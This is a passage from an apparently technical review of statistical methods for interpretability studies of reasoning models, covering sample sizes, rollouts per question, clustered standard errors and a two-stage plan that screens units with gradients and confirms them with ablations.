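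Checking results as they come in is also a form of multiple testing. If a researcher checks ten times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, her actual false-positive rate is about 19%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often she checks and whenever she stops.

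The simplest of these sequences are wide because they allow for the largest possible variance. Asiaee also tested a version based on betting, which narrows when the data vary little. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 13 heads restored 97% of the behaviour on the John-and-Mary task. The simple sequence needed 1,875 prompts to show that the circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and the betting version needed 102.

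Reasoning models would probably gain less, because at 60% accuracy a 0-or-1 outcome already has nearly the largest possible variance. Asiaee's method also requires scores within a fixed range. Rerun outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but a single gradient contribution in the toy chain can be as large as 500. Cutting off extreme values would narrow the interval but could bias the estimate.

### More chains or more questions

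*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A claim about a fixed prompt involves only prediction noise, so it needs many chains from that prompt. A claim about a whole subject such as geometry or programming also involves data noise, which more chains from the same few prompts can't remove.

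The unit whose true attribution is 0.15 on half of the questions and zero on the rest has an average attribution of 0.075. Even with unlimited rollouts per question, an estimate of that average from 10 questions would have a 95% interval of about ±0.05. With 100 questions, the interval would be ±0.015. But one rollout from each of 10,000 questions would give almost no information about any particular question.

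For an ablation, Miller's full formula gives the number of questions:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the unit's true effect across questions. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between rollouts of the same question, averaged over questions, with and without the unit, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the corresponding numbers of rollouts per question. Comparing the two versions on the same questions keeps $\omega^2$ small because a question's difficulty affects both.

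In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising $K$ from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest difference detectable at 80% power from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. GPQA-Diamond also has 198 questions, and Li and colleagues gained 8.6 points on it by amplifying the neurons that IPG selected. Under Miller's assumptions, a test with one rollout per question would usually miss a gain of that size. Those assumptions may be too pessimistic for comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, because the two probably do poorly on the same questions.

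Wang's measurements suggest that extra rollouts are often worthwhile, because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise across many pairs of models. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different when the analysis treated the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Comparing answers problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduced this threshold to 2–4 points.

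For an average over a whole task, though, one rollout per question remains the best use of a fixed total. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different quantity, on the condition that new prompts cost nothing extra. If a question does have its own cost $c_q$, and each rollout costs $c_r$, the best number of rollouts per question is

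$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are again the variances within and between questions. A new question might cost as much as ten rollouts, because someone has to write it and the researcher has to estimate its baseline. For the unit that helps on half of the questions, the formula then gives about 30 rollouts in each arm of an ablation test and about 330 for the gradient of a 1,000-token chain. For plain accuracy, with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, it gives 4 or 5.

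Nearly all the variance in a noisy gradient comes from the chains, so results from ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to attribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Spending the budget on more questions and differently worded prompts, instead of repeated answers, roughly halved the error.

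If the set of questions is fixed, some need more rollouts than others. *Position* (2025) proposes sampling each question a few times, estimating the standard deviation of its results, and dividing the remaining budget in proportion to those standard deviations. The estimates from the first round can be wrong. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of answering correctly four times in a row, which would give the question an estimated standard deviation of zero and no further rollouts. Setting a minimum number per question avoids this.

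Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variance. In one of his examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. The variation between answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. An attribution computed at the lower temperature would also describe a different distribution of chains.

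### Counting rollouts that are not independent

A sample of 100 questions with 32 rollouts each contains 3,200 rollouts, but not necessarily 3,200 independent pieces of evidence. Rollouts for the same question share its difficulty. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, by which repeated measurements multiply the variance by

$$1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of rollouts per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two rollouts for the same question. With evenly spread difficulty, $\rho$ is one third for accuracy and the factor is about 11. The 3,200 rollouts are then worth about 280 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is 3.4 times too small.

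For the toy gradient, $\rho$ is about 0.0001 and the factor is practically 1, because sampling noise is much larger than any difference between questions. The correction matters more as the researcher reduces that noise, so the standard errors should be computed from each question's average whether the noise is high or low. *GYROval* also cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrected standard errors, which tend to be too small with fewer. A study with ten questions has only ten groups, even if it samples 100 chains at every sentence.

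### What published budgets can detect

Some informal resampling experiments on reasoning models have used 12 or 20 rollouts per condition, while Bogdan and colleagues used 100. At worst, when the true proportion is 50%, these budgets measure a proportion to within the following margins:

| Rollouts | One proportion | Difference between two proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±0.28 | ±0.40 |
| 20 | ±0.22 | ±0.31 |
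| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 |

Twenty rollouts are enough to detect a jump in a chain's chance of success from 30% to 80%, but too few to detect that a unit has lowered it from 60% to 50%. If neighbouring positions show the same jump, the combined evidence for it is stronger than any one row of the table indicates.

Even 100 rollouts are few for finding the most important sentence in a chain. The average chain in Bogdan and colleagues' study has 144 sentences, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about seven that have no effect. A Bonferroni correction widens the margin of error for a difference from ±0.14 to ±0.25. Bogdan and colleagues also ignored replacements that kept the original meaning, so one of the two groups contains fewer than 100 rollouts. Average effects for a type of sentence, such as plans, are more reliable because they combine many sentences.

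Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs when measuring accuracy on small mathematics benchmarks. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the variation between average scores had fallen sharply by the tenth run. Ten runs on 30 problems require 300 rollouts to produce one accuracy figure for a model with no units altered.

Li and colleagues sample five rollouts per question, which gives 2,500 rollouts for their largest set of questions. If a fifth of the 550 tokens in an average chain were coin flips and a unit affected all of them, as in the toy case, the interval on the unit's attribution would be about ±0.11. It would be ±0.56 with 20 questions, the number from which they consider the estimates much more reliable. These figures are rough because IPG's printed formula and its reward-model outcomes differ from the toy case, and a sparse feature would be less noisy. Still, they suggest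 that 20 questions can identify only units with unusually large or concentrated effects.

### Screening with gradients, confirming with ablations

A sensible plan uses gradients to choose a shortlist and ablations to test it.

The researcher can first get rough values of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for the formulas above from a small pilot, with two or more rollouts on each of about 50 questions. She should allow a margin, because small samples can understate the noise. Before collecting the main data, she should also write down the claim, the smallest effect of interest and the number of units. A further check from *A Calibrated Instrument* is to compare two samples from the same unaltered model. If more than about 5% of such comparisons show significant differences, the error bars are too small.

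The main screening run then gives every unit a score. To estimate how much a score could vary, the researcher bootstraps by question, resampling questions together with their rollouts as in the stability test described earlier. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) resamples this way 10,000 times for its confidence intervals. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, which has a formula. A ranked list has no such formula, so the 100 resamples that Méloux and colleagues suggest are still useful for ranking.

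Ranking units by score divided by standard error works better here than ranking by score alone, because noise can otherwise fill the shortlist with units that mostly affect the wording.

Split-half agreement is a check that doesn't reuse any rollouts. The researcher splits the questions randomly into two halves, scores every unit on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$, the expected correlation between two full-sized runs is $2r/(1+r)$. Bogdan and colleagues did this for a measure of how narrowly each attention head focuses on particular sentences, and found a correlation of 0.67 between halves of their problems. This implies 0.80 for the full set. Under the normal model described earlier, only half of a top-5% list stays the same between runs at that level. Reaching 0.99 would take about 24 times as many problems as the full set.

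Splitting the rollouts within each question puts the same questions in both halves, so agreement between the halves shows whether there are enough chains, but not whether the result would hold for other questions.

Screening can be less strict than a final test, because the later ablations will remove false positives. At the toy noise level, about 27,000 gradient rollouts give a feature with a true effect of 0.15 an 80% chance of scoring above 99% of the features with no effect. The researcher then keeps the top 1% of the 24,576 features, which is 246, and ablates each one separately.

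With a Bonferroni correction for 246 tests, detecting an effect of 0.15 at 80% power takes about 245 rollouts in each ablated arm and 3,800 in the shared intact arm. The intact arm is larger because an error in it would affect every comparison. Screening and confirmation together take about 91,000 rollouts, while ablating all 24,576 features would take about 8.6 million.

A real effect has to pass both stages, so two stages with 80% power detect it only 64% of the time. Raising each to 90% brings overall power back to about 80%. The plan also misses units whose gradients are zero because of redundancy or saturation, however many rollouts it uses. Ablating some low-scoring units, alone and in groups, shows roughly how many important units the screening missed. Ablating equally active random units provides a control.

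Confirmation has to use fresh rollouts, including new ones from the intact model. A unit reaches the shortlist partly because of its true effect and partly because of favourable noise, and reusing the same rollouts would reproduce that noise. If all 24,576 features had no effect and each estimate had an interval of ±0.05, the highest score would still be about 0.10. On fresh rollouts, the expected score of that top feature would be zero.

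Real effects are exaggerated in the same way. If a unit's true effect is 0.05 and the standard error is also 0.05, the estimate passes a 5% significance test about one time in six. When it does, it averages about 0.12, more than twice the true effect. Fresh rollouts on the same questions remove the part of this exaggeration that comes from sampling chains. A claim about a whole task also requires fresh questions, because some units will have reached the shortlist by having unusually large effects on the original ones.
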